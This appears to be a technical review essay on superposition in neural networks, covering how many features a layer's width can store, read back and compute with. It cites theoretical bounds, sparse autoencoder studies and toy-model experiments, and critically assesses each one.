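Language models have more tokens than dimensions, so they must store their token embeddings in superposition. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its token embeddings cannot all be perpendicular. Guha rescaled the embeddings in dozens of open models to length one, measured the overlaps between them, and found two groups of models. In one, which contains most of the wider models, the overlaps cluster tightly around zero. In the other, the average overlap is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all the models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A high average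 might only mean that all the embeddings share one component, which would take up a single dimension. Their remaining components could still be nearly perpendicular.

Guha also estimates how many directions each model has room for, using the mean overlap plus two standard deviations as the tolerance. For Llama 2 7B, this tolerance is 0.0645. The formula for random directions then allows only about 277, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Guha concludes that training packs directions much more efficiently than chance. The formula for carefully placed directions allows about 40 million.

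This reasoning compares two different quantities. The packing formulas use the largest overlap in a set, but the measure used for the embeddings is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, which some pairs exceed. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that measure is 2/√4,096 ≈ 0.031, however many directions there are. The trained embeddings overlap about twice as much by the same measure. Some of the extra overlap is useful, since Guha finds that related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" point in similar directions. But the comparison does not show that training packs tokens more tightly than chance. Guha also warns that the absolute capacities are unreliable, because a small change in the tolerance changes them by orders of magnitude.

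### Loss and width

If interference limits language models, their errors should shrink predictably as they get wider. Liu and colleagues worked out the prediction with the toy model, using 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. Ranked from most to least common, the features had frequencies that fell as a power of their rank. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero.

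With little superposition, the network did not represent the rarer features, and its loss depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, it represented many more features than it had dimensions, and the loss came mainly from interference between them. The squared overlap between two feature directions in d dimensions averages about 1/d, so the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. This held for many frequency distributions, though the loss fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

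To test the prediction on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and the matching row of the unembedding matrix as its direction. They used open models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/d, where d is the model's width. They fitted the loss as C/dᵃ plus a constant for the unpredictability of text, and found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

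The agreement in the exponent is striking, but the overlaps add little further evidence. Random rows also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, and the proof of the Welch bound shows that no arrangement of a large vocabulary can have a mean much lower than that. A barely trained matrix would therefore pass the same test. The matrix does show that the models represent far more tokens with directions than they have dimensions, when they could have left the rare ones unrepresented.

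The exponent has other possible explanations. Wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the Chinchilla models, another family, the number of parameters grows as about d²·⁵. They acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its contribution may shrink at a similar rate. Godey and Artzi measured a weakening of the error signal at the output layer, which could also make narrow models worse. Training models that differ only in width would remove the effect of depth but not the weakening of the error signal.

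Treating tokens as the features is also a simplification, which Liu and colleagues call naive. Taken literally, it implies that the part of the loss due to width disappears once the width reaches the vocabulary size. If there are more real features than tokens, that part of the loss would persist beyond that width.

### When a network stops dropping features

The toy model also predicts when a network has room for all its features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it on 10,000 equally common and equally important features, with an average of k = 50 active at a time. Narrow networks split the features into two groups, giving one group vectors of roughly equal length and the other vectors of almost zero length, though nothing in the data distinguished them. The first group grew with width until it included every feature. At every width, the network represented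 more features than it had dimensions.

A simple comparison explains the change. Leaving out a feature costs an error that depends on how often it is on, whatever the width. Including it costs interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. For large networks with sparse inputs, Guo and colleagues derive these two losses per feature, up to constant factors:

- k/m for a feature that the network leaves out
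- (k²/(md)) ln(m/k) for a feature that it includes

The two are equal when d is about k ln(m/k), and the critical widths in the trained networks grew as this formula predicts. The critical width is the smallest at which this training recipe gives every feature a direction. It doesn't guarantee that each reading is accurate, and it doesn't measure what other weights could do.

For k = 50 active features out of m = 10,000, k ln(m/k) is about 265. The true threshold is some constant multiple of this, so only the comparisons are meaningful. With a million features and 50 active, the value is 495, less than twice as large. With 10,000 features and 100 active, it is 461. Doubling the number of active features therefore increases the required width almost as much as multiplying the total number of features by 100.

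Very common features complicate the formula. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network represented the common ones first, and those features took up more room. Representing every feature then required a wider layer, though the overall loss was lower. The experiments all used the toy model with independent features, so the results apply to language models only if those models store features in the same way.

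### Why dictionary size is not a count of features

Applying such a formula to a language model requires knowing m, the number of features, which nobody knows. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions called a dictionary. Guha cites a dictionary with millions of interpretable features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet as direct evidence of superposition, since the model's width is far smaller than that number.

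The researcher chooses the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training it. Any dictionary with more directions than dimensions has overlapping directions, even one trained on noise. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones, which may point in almost the same direction. Bereska and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 effective features per dimension in Pythia-70M, so that number may depend partly on the dictionary.

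In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared seven dictionaries of increasing size for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model of width 2,304. The dictionaries ranged from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, a 64-fold increase. The number of features that were active more than once in 10,000 cases rose from 15,973 to 249,566, a factor of 15.6. Since the layer was the same throughout, the smallest dictionary cannot have already counted most of those 249,566 features as part of a fixed inventory.

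Sarkar and Deka also estimated how much each feature affects the model's output and counted those above a threshold. The count rose by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. They interpret the gap as a sign that the model uses a limited number of directions and that larger dictionaries mostly add features with little effect.

The gap depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. They set the threshold so that exactly the top 2% of features in the smallest dictionary would pass, which fixed that dictionary's count at 328 in advance. With a threshold three-tenths as high, the number of causally used features grew 12-fold, and with one a tenth as high it grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. The researchers had decided beforehand that growth should stay below 10-fold at four or more of five thresholds. It did so at three, so they report the test as failed. They attribute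 the result at low thresholds to noise. In an appendix, they report that growth stayed between 4.0-fold and 4.7-fold across another series of thresholds, down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth at three-tenths.

The main comparison used dictionaries matched for the average number of features active at once. Without that control, the largest dictionary had 28,801 features above the threshold instead of 1,427. Even with the control, the number fell to 171 before rising again. Sarkar and Deka suggest that a feature's effect can split between two dictionary entries, so that neither reaches the threshold. If so, splitting could also explain part of the slow growth, because a large dictionary may divide an important feature into many entries that each look unimportant.

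Extrapolating the growth curve gives an estimated plateau of about 1,990, or 86% of the layer's width of 2,304. The curve was fitted to only four dictionaries, and the 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130. The quantity being estimated is a number of dimensions, which cannot exceed the layer's width, so the interval covers most of the possible values.

In a test with known answers, Sarkar and Deka generated data with 500 features, 50 of which affected the output, in 64 dimensions. None of the 24 runs recovered any of those 50 features' directions. Sarkar and Deka conclude that their count measures how much the dictionary's entries matter to the output but does not identify the directions the model uses. Similarly, Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on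 several standard evaluations.

If we calculate whether a language model's features fit in its width by taking the number of features, m, from the size of a dictionary, the result depends on a number that a researcher chose. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem because the task specifies the candidate features and how often each is active.

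## Checking that stored features can be read back

Even if the directions of all the features fit into a layer, the next layer may be unable to recover their values. Recovery depends on how many features are active at once, what kind of readout the next layer uses, and how precise the numbers are. A dimension count that leaves out any of these can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Two small cases

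In the shared code, one yes-or-no feature adds 1 to a single number h and another subtracts 1. Shi and colleagues compare readouts for this code by how much of each feature's variance the readouts explain. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, each has variance v = p(1 − p) and h has variance 2v. The covariance of h with the first feature is v, so their squared correlation is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2. A linear readout can therefore explain at most half of the first feature's variance, whatever p is.

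The ReLU readout is wrong with probability p², so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 and 89% at p = 0.1. When p is above 1/3, it explains less than half, and the linear readout does better.

The ReLU's advantage is that it gets the values right. If the next layer only needs to detect whether the first feature is on, testing whether h is above 1/2 gives the same results as using the ReLU.

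The second case has three directions in a plane, at 120° to each other, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If only the first feature is on, with value t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the readout is exact for any positive t. If two features are on with value 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout halves both values, but the right two features are still the only nonzero ones. If all three features are on with the same value, they cancel and the readout is zero.

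Negative values cause confusion with even fewer active features. Setting the first two features to +1 produces the same activations as setting only the third to −1. Whether the features can be read back from these three directions therefore depends on which inputs occur.

### Reading every combination correctly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover every feature's value to within ε on every input with at most k active features. Feature values lie between −1 and 1. The layer stores each feature i along a direction aᵢ, and the readout estimates its value by taking the dot product of a readout direction bᵢ with the activations.

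A width d of order k² log m is provably enough to read back m features when at most k are active at once. The proof assigns each feature a random direction and reads it along that direction. If all overlaps between directions are below ε/k, k active features can change a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. The packing estimate for random directions guarantees overlaps that small once d exceeds 4k² ln m / ε². For 10,000 features and a tolerance ε of 1/2, that is about 3,700 dimensions with five active features and 14,700 with ten. Since 10,000 dimensions are enough to make all the directions perpendicular, the guarantee is useful here only if very few features are active.

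Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear readout can do much better. For a fixed tolerance, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Proving this takes more than showing that crowded feature directions overlap, because the readout directions can differ from the feature directions, and each readout direction bᵢ only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. In one of their constructions, all the feature directions are almost parallel and a linear readout still works. So the high average overlaps that Guha measured between some models' token embeddings do not by themselves make the tokens hard to read.

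The proof of the lower bound has four steps:

1. Put the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ into an m-by-m table. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. By a theorem that Alon published in 2003, a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature changes the reading of the other by more than ε/k.
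3. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are many such pairs. There are enough that at least 2k features each disturb the reading of some single feature by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of those 2k features push the reading in the same direction. An input with exactly these k features on produces an error larger than ε.

The last step uses the worst combination for one reading, so the theorem does not apply to a network whose inputs never contain such combinations.

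Adding a ReLU does not get around the limit. Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for yes-or-no features, even when the readout only has to score above a threshold if the feature is on and below it if the feature is off. Adding a constant and a ReLU cannot help the readout do this, because they never reverse the order of two scores. In the code with +1 and −1, the ReLU reduced the average squared error, which the theorem does not cover.

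A readout that searches for the sparsest explanation needs far less width. Basis pursuit, the standard method, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers every input with k active features at a width of order k log(m/k). Random directions are suitable with high probability.

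Two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k features, so exact recovery requires every set of up to 2k feature directions to be linearly independent. This takes at least 2k dimensions. The three directions at 120° don't meet this requirement for k = 2.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, apply the two formulas to a million features with 100 active. They get about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and 20,000 for a linear readout. A typical transformer width, 4,096, is between the two. Both figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal one. The lower bound also requires ε to be above √5 × k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 in this example. A readout that always returns zero has an error of at most 1, so the bound as stated does not cover this case.

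A single layer cannot run such a search, because it applies one fixed matrix and then a ReLU. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative searches of this kind, but the iterations would take up layers. A budget based on k log(m/k) therefore reduces width but requires more depth.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested readouts on new combinations of features. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test pairs feature 1 with feature 3. A linear readout that was perfect on the training combinations could fail on the new ones. A sparse search using the true feature directions recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried. With directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, the search did not fix the errors,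 because many of those directions were wrong. A successful linear readout is evidence only about the kinds of combinations in its test data. In a small artificial task, researchers can often test every combination.

### Typical interference

Most combinations of active features cause much less interference than the worst one. Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features along random directions in 512 dimensions, and 32 of them are active with value 1. Each active feature changes the reading of another feature by about 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, with a random sign. These changes partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of active features, and here it is about √(32/512) = 0.25. In the worst case, the 32 active features are those that raise a given reading the most. They raise it by an average of about 0.13 each, for a total of about 4.3, or 17 times the typical interference.

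Even typical interference is too large to read all the features reliably. If the next layer treats any reading above 1/2 as "on", a feature that is off passes this threshold about 2.3% of the time. With 10,000 features, that gives around 230 false positives per input, compared with 32 features that are actually on. The next layer can usually read one chosen feature correctly, but reading all of them reliably requires more width.

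Vompa calculates how much more. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, a width of

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough for all m readings to be within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The active features can be any fixed set of k, as long as the choice does not depend on the directions. Here is how this compares with the guarantee for every combination, for 10,000 features, a tolerance of 1/2 and δ = 1%:

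| Active features | Width sufficient for every combination | Width sufficient for a fixed combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,700 | 580 |
| 10 | 14,700 | 1,160 |
| 32 | 151,000 | 3,700 |

The width now grows in proportion to k, as it does for sparse recovery, although the readout is still linear. So most of the gap between the two kinds of readout comes from requiring every combination to be read correctly.

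The weaker guarantee allows a huge number of failures. There are more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 features from 10,000, so a set of directions that fails on 1% of them fails on more than 10⁹⁰. That may not matter if the active features are a random selection, but it matters a great deal if the failing combinations are especially common in the task or if an adversary chooses the inputs.

Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with layer widths from 64 to 512 and up to 24 active features. An estimate based on the normal distribution closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare. The formula above is more cautious than that estimate, so somewhat narrower layers also work. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, partly because feature directions in those models may not be uniformly random.

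Real features also tend to occur together, which can make interference useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model of superposition to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of text. Words that often occur together ended up with similar directions. For example, the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", which usually made that reading more accurate because the two words tend to appear together. The effect was strongest in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay.

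In a simpler test with 12 correlated features, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations. Networks with six or more dimensions mostly arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. A formula that assumes independent features can therefore overestimate the width needed for familiar combinations. The learned overlaps help less with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of Christmas in July, and may be misleading.

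### Margins

Computers round numbers, which adds to the error from interference. How much rounding a readout can tolerate depends on its margin, the gap in score between the right answer and the best wrong one.

For m tokens spaced evenly on a circle of radius one, the right token scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/m), so the margin is

1 − cos(2π/m) ≈ 2π²/m².

It never reaches zero, but it falls from about 0.19 for 10 tokens to 0.002 for 100 and 0.00002 for 1,000.

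*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin of a point as its distance from the smallest convex region that contains all the other points. For tokens evenly spaced on the circle, this is the distance from a token to the line between its two neighbours, which is again 1 − cos(2π/m). No other arrangement in two dimensions makes the smallest margin larger.

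Extra width increases the margin quickly. With half as many dimensions as tokens, we can place the tokens in opposite pairs along perpendicular axes. Each token's dot product is then 1 with itself and 0 or −1 with the others, so the margin is 1. For 50 tokens, the margin rises from 0.008 at width 2 to 1 at width 25. Giving each token its own perpendicular direction takes 50 dimensions and yields the same dot-product margin. Alcala and colleagues prove that no arrangement has a margin above 1 by the distance measure until the width reaches m − 1.

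Training can find arrangements with large margins. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023), Jiang, Qu and colleagues studied classifiers with many more classes than dimensions and found that training maximises the smallest margin. They also proved this, under certain conditions, for a simplified model in which training can place the activations anywhere on a sphere.

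### Rounding

Rounding a number to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to one part in 256. Rounding to float16, another 16-bit format, can change it by up to one part in 2,048. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that giving the weights of a 28-layer model only 8-bit precision changed the token scores by up to about one unit. A change of that size often displaces a top token that leads by a fraction of a unit, but not one that leads by several units.

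Rounding can also destroy small margins that the layer has preserved. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) measured margins at about 257,000 positions in text processed by the language model Qwen3.5-4B. In bfloat16, the margins took only 223 different values. Repeating just the final multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic gave about 238,000, so rounding in the readout had removed detail that was present in the last layer's activations.

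Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found a hand-coded design that breaks for this reason. It represents position i by the list (i, 1, −i, −1), rescaled to length one. These lists all lie in one plane, and in exact arithmetic each has its largest dot product with itself. But in bfloat16, position 7 has a larger dot product with position 6 than with itself. The same happens at position 8 in float16, at 61 in 32-bit arithmetic and at 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic. The angle between neighbours shrinks roughly as 1/i², so the precision needed to tell them apart grows quickly with i.

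Their own construction represents each position in binary, with one dimension per bit, so the required width grows with the logarithm of the text length. Bfloat16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

The margin of a binary code with entries of +1 and −1 explains why this works. Seven dimensions are enough for 100 tokens. Each token scores 7 with itself and at most 5 with any other, so when the vectors are scaled to length one, the margin is at least 2/7 ≈ 0.29. For 131,072 tokens, 17 dimensions give a margin of 2/17 ≈ 0.12, compared with about one part in a billion on the circle. With 15 more dimensions than the circle, the binary code works in bfloat16, while the circle code fails even in 32-bit arithmetic.

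### How many messages fit

If precision is unlimited, a layer's width doesn't limit how much it can hold. A single number could store 10,000 yes-or-no features as its binary digits. A readout would need extreme precision to extract them, but a dimension count doesn't account for that requirement.

Suppose instead that each of the d numbers lies between −R and R, and that two values must be at least r apart to be distinguishable. As Shi and colleagues explain, the layer can then hold at most

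N = (1 + 2R/r)ᵈ

different messages. With values between −1 and 1 and a resolution of 0.01, each number has 201 distinguishable values, and three numbers are enough for a million messages. At a resolution of 0.5, each has only five values and a million messages take nine numbers.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, tested a bound of this type on real language models. They replaced the prompt with a few freely adjustable lists of d numbers and optimised these to make the model produce a chosen text exactly. The bound implies that the longest text a model can produce this way grows at most in proportion to the number of lists. The measured maximum length grew almost exactly in proportion, and success dropped sharply for longer texts. For natural text, the bound was about 8 to 20 times higher than the measured lengths. Adjusting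 the bound for the parts of the space that the models leave unused, and for the unequal regions that lead to different tokens, reduced the gap to about 5 to 11 times. Some of the remaining gap may come from the optimisation, which can fail to find a suitable prompt even when one exists.

An upper limit on the number of messages applies to every possible readout, but a particular readout may fail with far fewer. *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) derives a limit of about 2.41 decimal digits per dimension for codes that must survive rounding to bfloat16, so two dimensions could hold at most about 66,000 messages. On the circle, the margin falls below bfloat16's rounding error of one part in 256 at about 70 tokens. With m tokens, the distance between neighbours shrinks as 1/m, but the difference between their dot products shrinks as 1/m², so the dot-product readout runs out of precision long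 before the stored points become indistinguishable.

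## Adding the cost of computing with the features

A network usually stores features so that later layers can combine them into new ones. The weights of those layers have to specify which features go into each new one. A count that covers only storage and readout leaves out the capacity needed to specify these combinations.

The usual test case is the logical AND of two yes-or-no features, which is on only when both features are on. One ReLU neuron computes it exactly:

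x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The expression inside the ReLU is −1, 0 or 1 when none, one or both of the features are on, so the output is positive only when both are on. A network could use a separate neuron for every AND, but 1,000 features would then require 499,500 neurons, one for each pair. If few features are on at once, each neuron can contribute to many ANDs, and a layer may be able to compute more functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed this idea, called computation in superposition, using the example of absolute values, which take two ReLU neurons per feature if no features share neurons.

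### Counting the information in the weights

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound without using directions or overlaps. They fix one network design for a family of tasks and let only the weights change from task to task, so the weights must contain enough information to identify the task. For example, three ANDs can go into three output positions in six different orders. Two bits of weights have only four settings, so they cannot cover all six.

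For m′ ANDs, the argument has five steps:

1. Choose m′ pairs of features and keep them fixed. Each task in the family assigns the m′ ANDs to m′ output positions in some order, so there are m′! = m′ × (m′ − 1) × … × 1 tasks.
2. For each pair, take the input in which only those two features are on. Exactly one AND is then true, and the position of the single 1 in the output reveals where the task puts that AND. The m′ inputs together reveal the whole order.
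3. Tasks with different orders give different outputs on at least one of these inputs, so they need different weights. Weights with B bits in total have 2ᴮ settings, so B must be at least log₂(m′!).
4. By Stirling's formula, log₂(m′!) is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44). For a million ANDs, that is 18.5 million bits.
5. Suppose the network has a fixed number of layers, each with a d-by-d matrix of weights and a fixed number of bits per weight. The total number of bits is then proportional to d², so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

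If we ignore constant factors, computing a million outputs requires √(10⁶ × 20) ≈ 4,500 neurons, while storing a million features requires only log₂ 10⁶ ≈ 20 dimensions. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap. The number of features that d dimensions can store grows exponentially with d, while the number that d neurons can compute grows at most as d²/log d.

Including the constants makes the gap between the widths needed for storage and computing much smaller at this size. With one output on at a time and a tolerance of 1/2, the guarantee for random directions requires about 220 dimensions. A network with two square layers of width d and 8-bit weights has 16d² bits, so it needs a width of at least 1,075 to hold 18.5 million bits. Computing then takes about five times the width of storage, compared with more than 200 times in the rough count.

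Allowing mistakes doesn't lower the bound much. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε < 1/2 of the inputs, Adler and Shavit select a large set of orders, any two of which disagree on more than 2ε of the inputs. A network within the allowed error is then closer to its own order than to any other in the set, so its weights still identify the order. The set contains at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders. At an error rate of 10%, a million ANDs still need 14.5 million bits.

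The same bound applies to a network that only rearranges m′ stored features. The argument therefore measures how much information it takes to specify the wiring, and the ANDs add nothing to that amount.

The bound therefore depends heavily on whether the order of the outputs is part of the task. If any order will do, tasks differ only in which pairs they include. With 2,000 features there are about two million pairs, and specifying one million of them takes about two million bits instead of 18.5 million. If the task includes every pair, there is only one possible set, so the count gives no bound.

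### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to a design that can do every task in the family. Adler and Shavit point out that it sets no minimum for any particular task, and some tasks, such as leaving all the features in place or reversing the list, require almost no information. Adding two numbers is also a single function, so this argument gives no minimum width for an adder.

Converting a number of bits into a number of neurons also depends on depth and precision. A network with L layers of width d and b-bit weights has about bLd² bits. By this count, a network with 100 times as many layers could be ten times narrower, and going from 8-bit to 32-bit weights would halve the required width. Shi and colleagues therefore state the separation between storing and computing only for networks of fixed depth and for specified families of sparse tasks.

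A trained language model computes one function, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest applying the argument to the model's design before training. If training on every sufficiently different shuffling of an r-word text produced a different enough model, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not prove the premise, and it could easily be false, since models trained on two random shufflings might behave almost identically.

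### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any chosen set of m′ ANDs without error, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. If we ignore constants, that is about 20,000 neurons for a million ANDs, or 4.5 times the lower bound.

Their networks represent each feature by a small random set of roughly log m neurons. When a feature is on, it adds 1 to every neuron in its set. The next layer reads the feature by averaging over the set. The set shares few neurons with the sets of other active features, so the average is close to zero when the feature is off.

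Each AND also gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network computes the ANDs as follows:

1. The first matrix reads every feature and adds its value to the channels of all the ANDs that use it.
2. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If both inputs of an AND are on, the neurons in its channel hold 1. Otherwise they hold 0, apart from interference.
3. The second matrix averages over each channel and writes the results in a new random code.
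4. Further ReLU steps turn values below 1/2 into exactly 0 and the others into exactly 1.

The network never has to produce the full list of decoded features, which would be much longer than the layer. Adler and Shavit multiply the reading and writing matrices together in advance, so the network only has to run d-by-d matrices. Because the last step removes all the interference, errors do not build up over many such computations in a row.

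Output channels work well for features that appear in few ANDs. A feature that appears in more than m′^(1/4) of them, about 32 when m′ is a million, would feed into so many neurons that false matches become a problem. For these frequently used features, the construction gives each input a random set of neurons and reads an AND from the overlap between two sets. ANDs that combine a rarely used feature with a frequently used one need a third method.

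All of this assumes that at most two inputs are on. To allow k active inputs, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network on random halves of the features, so that every active pair appears without the other active features in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log m. With 2,000 features and three of them on, the factor is about 260, which raises the width from 20,000 neurons to five million. Using one neuron per AND would take only a million. So unless the hidden constants are very small, the near-optimal width is useful in practice only when inputs are extremely sparse.

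### All pairs at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive when at least two features in its subset are on. We can't tell which two from one neuron's output, so the readout for a particular AND averages over all the neurons that take input from both of its features.

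Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron takes input from each feature with a probability of 5%. A typical pair then shares 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. The average over these neurons depends on which features are on:

- If only the two features in the pair are on, all 25 neurons output 1 and the average is 1.
- If one feature in the pair and one other feature are on, only neurons connected to all three give a wrong output. That is typically one of the 25, so the average is about 0.05.
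- If two features outside the pair are on, a wrong output requires a connection to all four, and the average is about 0.0025.

With two features on, a threshold of 1/2 gets almost all the 499,500 ANDs right using one-fiftieth as many neurons. A few fail because the random connections are uneven. By a rough binomial estimate, a wrong reading reaches 1/2 in a few dozen of the half a billion or so ways to combine a pair with a third feature.

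To guarantee that every reading is within ε of the right answer, Hänni and colleagues use a connection probability of log² m/√d. They prove that a width of order log⁸ m/ε² is then enough for any fixed number of active features. As m grows, this becomes negligible compared with the number of pairs, but the eighth power is enormous at realistic sizes:

| Features (m) | Neurons with one per AND | (ln m)⁸ |
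|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 5.2 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 52 million |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 310 million |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 1.3 billion |

The last column leaves out the constant factor and the tolerance, and including a tolerance of 0.1 would make its values 100 times larger. So the guarantee saves nothing until there are more than about 10,000 features. The example with 10,000 neurons suggests that the theorem is very conservative, although that example has only two active features and a few errors.

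### Where the weights are

A width of log⁸ m for m²/2 outputs is compatible with the lower bound of Adler and Shavit, even though that bound is larger, of order m√(log m) for that many outputs, because the two results assume different shapes for the weight matrices. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, the input is a list with one number per feature, and every AND has its own row in the readout matrix. That matrix has d weights for each of the m²/2 ANDs, which is more than enough to specify their order. The lower bound on bits still holds, but the step from bits to neurons fails because it assumes square matrices.

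A stored vector can support a huge number of computations if we don't count the readout. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study ANDs that a network reads directly from stored features with random directions. The readout for features i and j takes the dot product of the activations with wᵢ + wⱼ. Without interference, this is 0, 1 or 2 when none, one or both of the features are on, so the natural threshold is 1.5. The paper gives formulas for the width above which this readout works and below which it fails, in the limit of many features.

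For 10,000 features with 10 on at a time, the formulas give between 1,150 and 1,840 dimensions for all 50 million ANDs, depending on the threshold and on what counts as success. Only 45 pairs have both features on, while 99,900 have exactly one on and could wrongly pass the threshold, so raising it to about 1.6 reduces the width needed for an error-free result. Bringing the average number of errors close to zero takes more width than making it unlikely that any error occurs, because a rare unlucky draw can cause many errors at once. In every case, Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector, not the readout, which has a separate unit for each of the 50 million ANDs.

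The required width changes when the outputs have to go back into a narrow layer for further computation. For this case, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that reduce the accumulated error. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of active features, their construction needs a width of m^(2/3) for circuits with m features per layer. A width of 1,000 would then handle about 32,000 features, compared with about a million for Adler and Shavit's construction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to applying a threshold after each stage.

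Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights represents all pairwise ANDs, meaning that a linear readout can approximately recover each one. They therefore caution that finding a feature in a layer's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it.

### Whether training finds shared computation

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs AND task and found dense circuits. It restricted the number of neurons but allowed plenty of parameters, so its networks are far from the limits Adler and Shavit derive.

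Another task has led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. The input has 100 features, most of them zero on any given example and the others between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix embeds the features in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. A single MLP layer adds its output to the stream, and the network reads the result along the same embedding directions. For a feature with value x, the target is x + ReLU(x), so the stream can supply x and the neurons only need to add ReLU(x).

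A naive solution uses one neuron for each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than the naive solution and spread the work for each feature over several neurons. This looked like computation in superposition, but the researchers called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than it should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the input comes out of the residual stream as x − Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply ReLU(x) + Mx. The task therefore includes an unintended linear mixing of the inputs.

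Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain network with 50 neurons on ReLU(x) + Mx and varied M to isolate its effect. With the M from the embedding, they reproduced the original results, and random matrices gave a similar advantage. With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the naive solution, which computes half the features exactly and ignores the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and the square of a positive value averages 1/3, so ignoring an active feature gives an average squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all the features, the naive solution's error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

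The researchers also tested whether the mixing only helps training find a shared solution that would work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it with M = 0. Its error went straight back to the naive level, which counts against that explanation.

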